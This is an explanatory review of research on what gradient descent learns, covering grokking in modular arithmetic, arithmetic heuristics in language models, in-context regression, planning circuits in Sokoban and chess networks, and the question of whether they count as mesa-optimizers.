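But a preference for common patterns can also leave rare ones unlearned. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, which together make up much of any text. They reproduced the problem with images of digits by adding about 10,000 invented categories, each a thousand times rarer than any of the ten digits. Plain gradient descent learned the digits but almost nothing about the invented categories, which made up half the data, while Adam made progress on both.

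The most common pattern may be misleading. In one standard set of photographs, water birds usually appear in front of water, so the rule "water means water bird" is right for most of the training images. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that on the groups of images where such shortcuts fail, networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with plain gradient descent. They also proved, for a small network, that plain gradient descent can settle on one simple feature where Adam uses two. The averaging effect therefore favours common patterns, and whether that produces a general method depends on the data.

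### Pope's hypothesis

Shard theory leads people to expect many context-bound influences inside a network. However, one of its two founders proposed in *Hypothesis* (Pope, 2022) that gradient descent is biased towards general circuits over collections of shallow ones, because general circuits get credit for more of the training data.

Suppose a transformer has to memorise two answers. It could use a separate attention head (a part that looks up information elsewhere in the input) for each answer, or one head that recognises both inputs and produces both answers. Training reinforces the combined head on both examples, but each single-purpose head on only one. Updates for other examples also tend to damage a circuit that they don't use. In a set of 1,000 examples, a circuit that serves only one is reinforced once per pass and can be damaged by the updates for the other 999. "General" here means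 only that a circuit handles more training examples, and the combined head would still fail on new inputs.

Pope suggests that a network's shallow heuristics can develop into a general algorithm as the circuits behind them repeatedly merge. Take multiplication modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the product by 97. The rule "multiply as usual" works while the product is below 97, so it gets 8 × 9 = 72 right. The rule "multiply and subtract 97" works for products from 97 to 193, so it correctly gives 23 for 10 × 12. A network could collect many such rules, then replace them all with a single circuit that works out how many times to subtract 97.

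Pope had not tested the hypothesis, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, preferred another explanation for how networks generalise after memorising. He argued that storing a table of answers takes a complicated program with many parameters, and each entry gets support from only one example, so the network may never become fully confident in its stored answers. That leaves a small gradient, which can push the network toward a simpler general solution. Shah agreed that gradual merging was probably how most networks learn, but he thought a sudden late improvement happens in tasks where there is no useful intermediate step between a table and the true method.

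Shah suggested testing a much higher learning rate, which should speed up the rest of training if the gradients after memorisation are merely small. The researcher Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, where a tenfold increase shortened the later phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. On a harder task with permutations, no increase helped. In Pope's runs, a tenfold increase prevented generalisation, but a fiftyfold increase made it faster. Shah conceded that raising the rate doesn't work in general. Pope thought faster convergence wouldn't have favoured either explanation.

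### Picking the low-hanging fruit

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues for nearly the opposite of Pope's conclusion. Gradient descent follows whatever lowers the loss now, so it should learn and keep easily found partial solutions, even when a simpler overall solution exists. For example, if two circuits each lower the loss independently, and each needs ten parameters set correctly from two possible settings, finding one and then the other would take at most 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, guesses. A single circuit of 20 such parameters that is useless until complete could take 2²⁰, or about a million. Gradient descent doesn't guess blindly, but it still has little gradient to follow when a circuit's parts are useless separately.

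The post reports an experiment with images that each combined a handwritten digit with a background pattern, either of which was enough to determine the image's label. The network learned to use both, at comparable rates. This is consistent with gradient descent learning anything useful, but it doesn't show that gradient descent passes over general methods, because using the digit was no more general than using the pattern.

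Pope and the post partly describe different things. Averaging affects how fast a component grows once it starts to help, while the low-hanging-fruit argument concerns which components can start. A general method can therefore beat shallow rules if its first pieces are useful by themselves, but it can lose to them if they remove most of the error before it begins to form. Modular addition is the case researchers have examined most closely.

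### Memorisation followed by an algorithm

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. This modulus allows 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the others. Power, Burda and colleagues (2021), in *Grokking*, found that small transformers trained on such tasks first learned the training answers and did badly on the rest. With much longer training, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

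Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the network had learned. It places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. As Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, summarise it, the network scores each candidate answer *c* by adding up a few terms of the form

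cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for different whole numbers *k*. For 100 + 20, the candidate 7 leaves a difference of 113, which is a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. The wrong candidate 8 does almost as well when *k* = 1, with a cosine of 0.998, but when *k* = 40 its cosine is −0.61. Several values of *k* together make the right answer stand out. *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out that the training data contained only questions and answers, with nothing about how to compute them.

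This is a general method, and gradient descent found it using a separate correction for every parameter. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circuit grew smoothly while accuracy on new pairs seemed stuck. That fits Pope's gradual account better than the idea that training drifts until it reaches the right solution by chance. But the circuit grew alongside the stored answers and then replaced them, which gives less support to Pope's suggestion that the stored answers merge into the algorithm.

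The algorithm's parts are also useful separately, since each value of *k* gives some information about the answer without the others. In the modular-addition runs reported in the low-hanging-fruit post, the circuits for different values combined into a general method. They usually formed one after another, as a greedy process would produce, but pairs and triples formed together more often than independent discoveries would explain. The post concludes that there is evidence for both mechanisms.

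### Why the general circuit takes over

Varma, Shah and colleagues turned the idea that the general solution is simpler into a testable theory. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. Once the network gets the training examples right, raising the correct answers' scores further makes it more confident and lowers the loss, but this usually requires larger weights. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Together, these two pressures favour circuits that produce high scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficient.

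Memorising takes more weight with every new training example, whereas the general method takes the same weight however many examples it covers. If storing each answer took one unit of weight and the general method took 1,000 units in total, the two would need equal weight at 1,000 examples. Training should favour memorising below this critical dataset size and the general method above it. The general method appears after a delay because memorising is faster to learn.

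To test the theory, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and trained them further on a small subset of the same examples. The networks went back to memorising. With subsets of about 800 to 1,000 pairs, accuracy on the other pairs ended up around 70% in some runs, and with much smaller subsets it collapsed. The strength of weight decay hardly affected the result. Varma and colleagues also predicted that networks might stop at middling accuracy when memorising and the general method were about equally efficient, and at least six of 200 runs did so.

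Throughout this experiment, each parameter received its own correction and training aimed at the same loss, but the number of examples determined whether the network kept a general method or a lookup table. The starting weights also mattered, since networks that began with random weights needed around 2,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy, about twice as many as those that already had the algorithm and were losing it.

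Batch averaging alone is unlikely to explain grokking in these networks. Varma and colleagues used a version of Adam on the whole training set at every step, and in that setting the rescaling should remove the advantage of shared weights. The networks still came to rely on the general circuit. The two-weight calculation is only a rough guide because real circuits overlap in their weights, but weight decay seems a better explanation in this case.

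### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which their theory doesn't explain. They guessed that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. Later experiments have made this gap more important. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports a two-layer network that generalised without weight decay after training on 80% of the pairs, and attributes this mainly to the symmetries of addition.

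*When Data Falls Short* treats the growing weights as evidence against the efficiency account. The growth shows that a network can generalise without its weights shrinking. But efficiency is measured by the weight a circuit needs to produce a given score, so a network whose scores are rising can grow in weight while still moving towards the more efficient circuit. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the two circuits at equal scores in networks trained without weight decay.

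Once a network gets every training answer right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights without changing any answer. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that this scaling delays generalisation and eventually causes rounding errors that stop learning altogether. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by limiting the scaling, which keeps training going long enough for the general method to form.

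Weight decay may also matter for keeping the general method, although the evidence conflicts. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalised without weight decay, then lost the ability after about ten million steps on the same data. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay from a network that had already learned a bracket-matching task reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The second network might have deteriorated with much longer training, or the difference between the tasks might explain the results.

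Other work still finds a leading role for regularisation, the family of methods that includes weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports results consistent with regularisation being a primary driver of grokking, and finds that an apparent difference between transformers and simpler networks came mostly from the optimizer and the regularisation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tries to predict grokking by comparing the times that memorising and generalising each take. But when its experiments varied weight decay, this comparison did not improve on a prediction based on the modulus and the amount of decay. Grokking is still well described as a race between memorising a table quickly and learning a general method more slowly, but nobody has a formula that reliably predicts which will win.

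### Partial rules in language models

Language models are trained on arithmetic scattered through text about other subjects. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined several of these models, including Llama 3, as they answered short problems without written working. A small fraction of the neurons each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the scores of the answers that fitted it. Some responded when the result fell in a certain range, and others when a number had a certain remainder or pattern of digits. The researchers found neither a single algorithm nor a table of stored answers.

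Several rules can combine to give an answer that none of them gives alone. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and another for results ending in 8 would together leave 158, 168 and 178. Further rules could then favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off neurons whose rules applied to a given problem, the models did worse on it. They also followed one model through its training and found that the heuristics were already the main source of its correct answers early on. They found no late switch to a different mechanism like the one in grokking.

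This is some of the best evidence that gradient descent builds bundles of local rules, but later work complicates it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method related to the one in grokked networks. The two findings overlap, because a neuron that fires whenever the answer ends in 8 implements a heuristic, and its activity is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Whether a set of such neurons is a bag of rules or an imperfect algorithm depends partly on how well their outputs fit together.

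*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active in text not presented as arithmetic, such as citations where the year of a journal issue follows from its volume number. The rule covers only one pair of final digits but works in a wide range of contexts. Batch averaging would favour such a component because it helps with every kind of text that involves the same step.

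Differences in training may explain why the small networks found a nearly perfect algorithm while the large ones relied on partial rules. The small networks had one task, a limited set of inputs and thousands of passes over the same data. A language model rarely sees each problem, and even a rough estimate improves its predictions. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of grokking requires a gap between the memorising and general circuits, and that realistic tasks usually have many circuits in between. Both kinds of network received a correction for each parameter, so the form of the feedback can't account for the difference.

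### Regression and the number of tasks

The clearest experiment on the breadth of training uses regression, which means fitting a line or its higher-dimensional equivalent to data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers a sequence of inputs *x* and noisy outputs *y* = *w*·*x* + noise. A hidden list of numbers *w*, fixed within each sequence, defined the task. The transformer had to predict each output from the earlier pairs without changing its weights.

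They drew a fixed number of tasks, *M*, before training and used only those. A transformer could then succeed in either of two ways. It could memorise the *M* tasks, work out which ones fit the examples and average their predictions, giving each task a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(*y* − *w*·*x*)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it could ignore the list and use ridge regression, which finds the *w* that makes

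Σ(*y* − *w*·*x*)² + σ²|*w*|²

as small as possible. This works for any task drawn from the same broad distribution, including tasks that never appeared in training.

Suppose a model has memorised lines through the origin with slopes of 1 and 3. If the noise is small and the model sees the points (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), it will choose the slope of 3 and predict 12 at *x* = 4. Ridge regression will predict a value close to the correct answer, 10.

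With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose past a threshold (between about 16,000 and 33,000 in the main experiment), their predictions approached those of ridge regression. The architecture, loss and optimizer were the same on both sides of the threshold. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 model predicts a change in this direction as the number of situations grows.

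Above the threshold, the transformers learned the general method, even though it did slightly worse on the training tasks than using the exact list of those tasks, which gives the lowest possible loss. Limited capacity could be part of the reason, since storing 30,000 tasks takes a lot of it. Limited training time could also contribute, because each stored task helps with only one sequence in 30,000, while the general method helps with all of them.

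Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found that with an intermediate number of tasks, transformers first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised in the tasks they had seen. This is the reverse of grokking, where the general method comes after the memorised one, so training for longer doesn't always favour generality. In modular addition the general method was slow to learn but efficient once learned, while in these regressions it was quick to learn but memorising the tasks eventually gave a lower loss. Turner's suggestion that training on many tasks strengthens shared abilities fits the results of Raventós and colleagues, but the general method's advantage can be temporary when the list of tasks is finite.

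### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Ridge regression describes what those transformers predicted, but not how they computed it. A transformer might carry out gradient descent internally, using the examples in its prompt as training data. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simplified attention layer can do this.

Start with *w* = 0 and measure the error by half the average of (*w*·*x*_i − *y*_i)² over *N* examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

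*w* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*_i *x*_i

and the prediction for a new input *x*′ is therefore

(η/*N*) Σ *y*_i (*x*_i · *x*′)

An attention layer compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. If the match is a plain dot product *x*_i · *x*′ and the information is *y*_i, the layer computes this sum. More layers can carry out more steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such layers on regression problems, starting from random weights. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. Networks with several layers matched a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps.

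According to the 2025 essay, separate corrections would build a loop only by a big coincidence. The trained networks did contain several rounds of an iterative procedure, each in its own layer, which the essay had described as necessary. But this took no coincidence, because one step already reduces the error and a second reduces it further. The essay's main objection was about procedures whose parts are worth little until the others exist, so this result doesn't answer it.

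The simplifications also matter. The layers used linear attention, which omits softmax, the step that turns matches into proportions in ordinary transformers. A single linear layer trained on regression can learn little else, and Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best such layer performs a form of gradient step. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that in deeper transformers, predictions improved from layer to layer in a pattern closer to Newton's method, which uses curvature and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Several algorithms can make similar predictions, so matching outputs is weak evidence for any one of them.

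Full language models are even further from the simplified case. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) compared a language model given examples in its prompt with the same model trained on those examples by gradient descent. The two behaved differently, for instance in how they responded to the order of the examples.

Even in the simplest networks, the internal procedure adjusts an estimate of *w* to reduce a squared error. It arguably fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because it moves through possible values of *w* towards ones that score better. But it doesn't choose among actions by predicting their results, so a network could contain it and still walk into the blocked corridor.

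## Game-playing networks that learned to look ahead

A bad move in chess or a puzzle can lose the game many moves later, so we might expect gradient descent to build look-ahead into a network that plays these games. However, there are two arguments for expecting it to build rules instead.

### The cost of search and the problem of loops

The 2019 argument for learned search relies partly on search being a short program, but short programs can be extremely slow. Shuffling cards until they happen to be in order takes one line to describe, but sorting ten cards this way takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, whereas gradient descent is constrained by how much computation the network can do. Developers fix a network's size in advance, so it does the same amount of computation on every input, and search uses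 up steps and working memory that a better set of rules could have used. If a network has 50 layers and each round of proposing and evaluating takes five, it has time for only ten rounds. On this view, gradient descent will usually produce a network that uses all of its computation for rules.

People who make this argument allow an exception for tasks with so few regularities that no practical set of rules works well, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes. The argument also covers only systems that compare candidates. Gradient descent could still favour systems that steer towards a target without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

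The other argument is the one about loops in *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*. The essay adds that this also undermines the argument from brevity. A programming language can express a loop in a few characters, but search isn't compact in a transformer because every round needs a separate copy.

The experiments on in-context regression made the author doubt the argument for a time. In a footnote, the author also exempts recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and admits that they "scare me a bit more".

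The exemption makes sense mathematically. If a recurrent network uses a weight *w* at steps 1 to *T*, the correction for *w* is based on the sum

∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*w*₁ + … + ∂*L*/∂*w*_T

where *L* is the loss and *w*_t stands for the weight's use at step *t*. A weight that helps to extend a plan by one square gets credit every time such an extension helps, and an improvement to one round improves them all.

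### Sokoban and its training signal

Most of the evidence on recurrent networks comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the level unsolvable. In these experiments, a program randomly generates levels with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area. These conditions are close to the exception that the argument from cost allows.

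*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its main version has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines information from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, making nine updates in sequence, and carries its memory over to the next move. Information spreads by one square per update, except through a shortcut that shares averages and maxima across the whole board. The design has a loop and a memory laid out like the board, but no simulator of the game and no list of candidate moves.

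In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 per step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps without removing a box from a target earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. Guez and colleagues give the penalty per step as 0.01.

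Both groups used a policy-gradient method. For each action *a*_t, training moves the weights along

(*g*_t − *v*_t) ∇log π(*a*_t)

where π(*a*_t) is the probability the network gave to the action, *g*_t estimates the total reward from that point on, with later rewards counting for less, and *v*_t is the network's own prediction of that total. If the network predicted 6 and the result was 8, training makes the action more likely, with a weight of 2. The feedback arrives at every step, though most steps bring only the small penalty, and every parameter gets its own correction. Each update in Taufeeque and colleagues' training covered 20 steps from each of 256 games. No part of this signal tells the network what a plan is.

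Guez and colleagues compared DRC with other networks on levels that none of them had trained on:

| Network | Levels solved after a billion training steps |
|---|---|
| DRC | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, with no recurrence) | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 92% |
| I2A (imagines futures with a learned model) | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a map-shaped memory | 74% |
| ATreeC (structured like a search tree) | 57% |

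The two networks with built-in machinery for planning did worse than three generic ones. Recurrence alone was not enough, since the recurrent network without a map-shaped memory solved only 74% of levels. DRC copes with new levels, learns from fairly few examples and improves when it has more time to compute, and Guez and colleagues inferred from this behaviour that it plans. A large set of rules might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

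### Reading a plan and changing it

If the network has a plan, researchers should be able to read it before the agent carries it out. Bush, Chung and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) using linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. For each square, the probe took the 32 numbers that one layer stored there and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have worked out the solution itself, and a similar probe given the picture of the board instead did far worse. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

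Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But a probe may pick up information that the network stores without using, so both groups also edited the plans to test whether the network used them.

Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could push a box to its target by a short route or a longer one. Left alone, it took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the longer one. With these edits in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the longer route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. In levels with a choice of walking routes, the edits worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns.

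On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of about 24,000 cases. Some of the failures may also reflect planning, because the network seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any that worked without an obvious dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Once they stopped editing a bad plan, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

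Edits to the agent's own walking route worked only 7.1% of the time on these levels, compared with 98.8% on Bush and colleagues' levels. A later study offers an explanation for the difference. The walking plan affects behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and Bush and colleagues' levels offered a choice of walking routes to a region containing all the boxes.

### How the network builds a route

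That later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced the planning to particular weights. The network's three layers have a total of 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. Of these, 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

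Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6. The picture of the board activates the "right" channel at the box and in column 5, next to the target. One set of weights extends the route forwards from the box into column 3, while another extends it backwards from the target into column 4. The two segments meet to form a complete route.

A wall in column 4 produces a negative number there. The weights that extend routes also carry this negative number back towards the box, which weakens the blocked segment and lets a detour replace it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression,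 both stayed active. They found the same components in four other networks trained from different random starts.

These weights encode where a push moves a box and that walls stop it, so they contain part of a model of the game. The method also suggests why the argument that planning takes too much computation fails here. That argument is strongest if a network has to evaluate each candidate plan separately, but DRC extends many routes at once and shares computation between them. With 64 squares and four directions, 256 numbers are enough to mark every possible push, however many routes include it.

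### Extra time to think

More time should help a planner, but not a fixed set of rules that has already given its answer. Guez and colleagues made trained networks process the same picture several times before their first move. This raised DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but did not improve the simpler recurrent network.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. The agent solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the agent put the first box in these levels on a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution. The plans that the probes read also became longer and more accurate during the extra steps. Bush and colleagues found the same over 15 extra rounds of computation. They also tested versions of the network saved during training and found that it began to benefit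 reliably from extra time only once probes could read its plans well.

The agent also gave itself time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor, and the plan improved about 60% faster during them than at comparable moments. Giving the agent six steps to think beforehand removed about 75% of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues then retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, and standing still replaced many of the circles. A few circles may be accidents, but the network seems to have learned that hurrying loses more points than waiting, although it was never rewarded for thinking itself.

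### Is it search?

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that DRC does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, predicting how good each is and picking the best. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan. The thinking time DRC needed for a level also didn't match the amount of work a standard search program did on it.

The 2025 study found competing routes in the network and a mechanism that chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the network a mesa-optimizer and regard it as proof that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist. A route's strength works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it, but it doesn't account for the route's length, even though each step reduces the reward. The network still tends to take short routes because they connect box and target sooner and then suppress the competing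 routes. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to search for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. DRC represents which routes reach a target without hitting a wall and selects among them, so it seems to meet the definition for that part of the task. Its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process and isn't part of any represented objective. DRC is a recurrent network, which the 2025 essay exempted. It therefore refutes the broad claim that separate corrections can't build search, but not the narrower claim about transformers.

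Networks without recurrence can also represent plans. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study included a ResNet that keeps no memory between moves. A probe of all its layers predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, and the plan took shape over the early and middle layers. Recurrence still helped, since DRC solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels after two billion training steps and the ResNet solved 59.4%, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. The study didn't establish whether the ResNet compared alternatives.

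### Look-ahead in a chess transformer

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search, which tries out continuations and evaluates the resulting positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Given a board position, it computes a probability for each legal move, using each layer once.

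They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it, the pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook. Counting each player's turn as one move, the checkmate is the third.

The transformer stores separate information for each square, so the researchers could replace the information on one square with what the network had computed for a slightly different position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from squares directly involved in the first move or the altered position, the next most influential square produced the equivalent of a fall from 50% to only about 37%. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15%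 on an untrained copy of the network. Part of the mechanism was an attention head that often passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in over a tenth of the puzzles.

The chess result is better evidence against the loop argument than the Sokoban result, because no weight in the chess network acts in more than one layer. But Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along only one line of play, not whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied positions with two good lines and found that disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as it should if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint and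 seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. How much the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

Leela's training makes its look-ahead less surprising than DRC's. The network learned from games that an earlier version had played using tree search. For each position, it was trained to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. If the search spent 700 of 1,000 visits on one move, the target for that move was 70%. Training therefore rewarded the network for matching the search's results. But the target covered only the immediate move, not the later moves that Jenner and colleagues found inside the network.

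Look-ahead doesn't always decide Leela's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these puzzles, and the part of the network that predicts the winner rated the right move above the chosen one in 97% of them. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of cases the late layers replaced a forceful move with a quiet one. When the researchers altered the network's activity to weaken its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

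A general preference for safety can therefore override a correct calculation. This is closer to Turner's picture, in which planning is one of several influences on a decision, than to one in which a single planner governs every choice. It also supports part of the argument from cost, since rules of thumb still strongly influenced the decision even in a network that can look ahead.

### Separate rules in an Othello network

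The best-known contrary case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that takes a list of moves in the board game Othello and predicts which moves are legal next, which requires tracking which discs have changed colour. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network does this with many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks the discs next to A4 as that player's. Other neurons handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The post describes it as possible but unlikely that the network also contains a single compact method.

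This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a patchwork of rules even where a short general rule exists. It is weak evidence about planning, because the training games consisted of random legal moves with no opponent to beat, so looking further ahead would not have improved the predictions. The architecture may also have encouraged the patchwork. DRC applies the same weights to every square, so what it learns about pushing a box in one corner works in every corner, but nothing in Othello-GPT makes it use the same rule for different squares.

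### How far the planning extends

DRC passes a version of the blocked-corridor test. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network revised its route when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. Guez and colleagues also found that its success fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of the four it trained on.

The network's planning ability is limited, though. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage, which accepts only one board size, and tested it on levels designed by people. It solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. In a simple zigzag corridor, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on every larger one, however much time it had to compute. Part of the problem was that the network's representation of a long route faded before the route was complete. In the 2025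 study, multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 was enough for the network to solve a level 40 squares wide. The network also occasionally gets stuck trying to put two boxes on the same target.

The network's goal is also fixed. It learned to push boxes onto targets, and making it leave a box where it is requires editing its activity. Leela's network is likewise limited to winning at chess, so neither is a general planner. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another DRC network that played a version of Pac-Man, but it had trained separately on that game. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

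### Recurrence, variety and feedback

The experiments varied recurrence more thoroughly than any other possible cause of this planning. Networks with more rounds of computation per move generally planned further and solved more levels. Adding layers could partly replace repeating them. Guez and colleagues found that a network with nine layers, run once per move, eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, while one with three layers, run three times per move, solved 91.5%. The nine-layer network learned more slowly at first. Both networks kept their memory from one move to the next, so both were recurrent, but to different degrees.

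Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels, using 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000. With 10,000, the three-layer network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and a one-layer version's was 33.5 points lower. With only 1,000, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on, perhaps because there were too few easy ones to learn from. The variety of levels therefore mattered, but all the levels came from one game, and these comparisons measured only success, not whether the networks trained on fewer levels still formed plans.

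These studies differed least in the form of the feedback. In a side experiment, Guez and colleagues trained the same networks to copy an expert's moves, and again the larger one did better on new levels. Sokoban rewards, expert moves and Leela's visit counts are different sources of feedback, but gradient descent turned each of them into a correction for every parameter. None of the studies trained a network by scoring it as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether that would have produced planning sooner, or planning that looked further ahead.

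## Reasoning models rewarded once per answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, sometimes for thousands of words, before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Each answer gets one score, much as an animal's life does under natural selection, but gradient descent uses that score to adjust every parameter. The two claims therefore lead to opposite predictions about what these models learn.

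Written reasoning also gives a transformer a loop in which the same weights act in every round, as in a recurrent network. If a model checks its work 20 times in a successful answer, the reward reinforces checking 20 times.

### Credit from a single score

A common method for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO gives each one an advantage, which is its reward *r*_i minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

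*A*_i = (*r*_i − *r̄*) / σ

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. Training then moves the weights along

(1/4) Σ_i *A*_i Σ_t ∇log π(token *t* of answer *i*)

where a token is a word or part of one. In the basic version, which rewards only the outcome, every token shares its answer's advantage, even the tokens of a false start.

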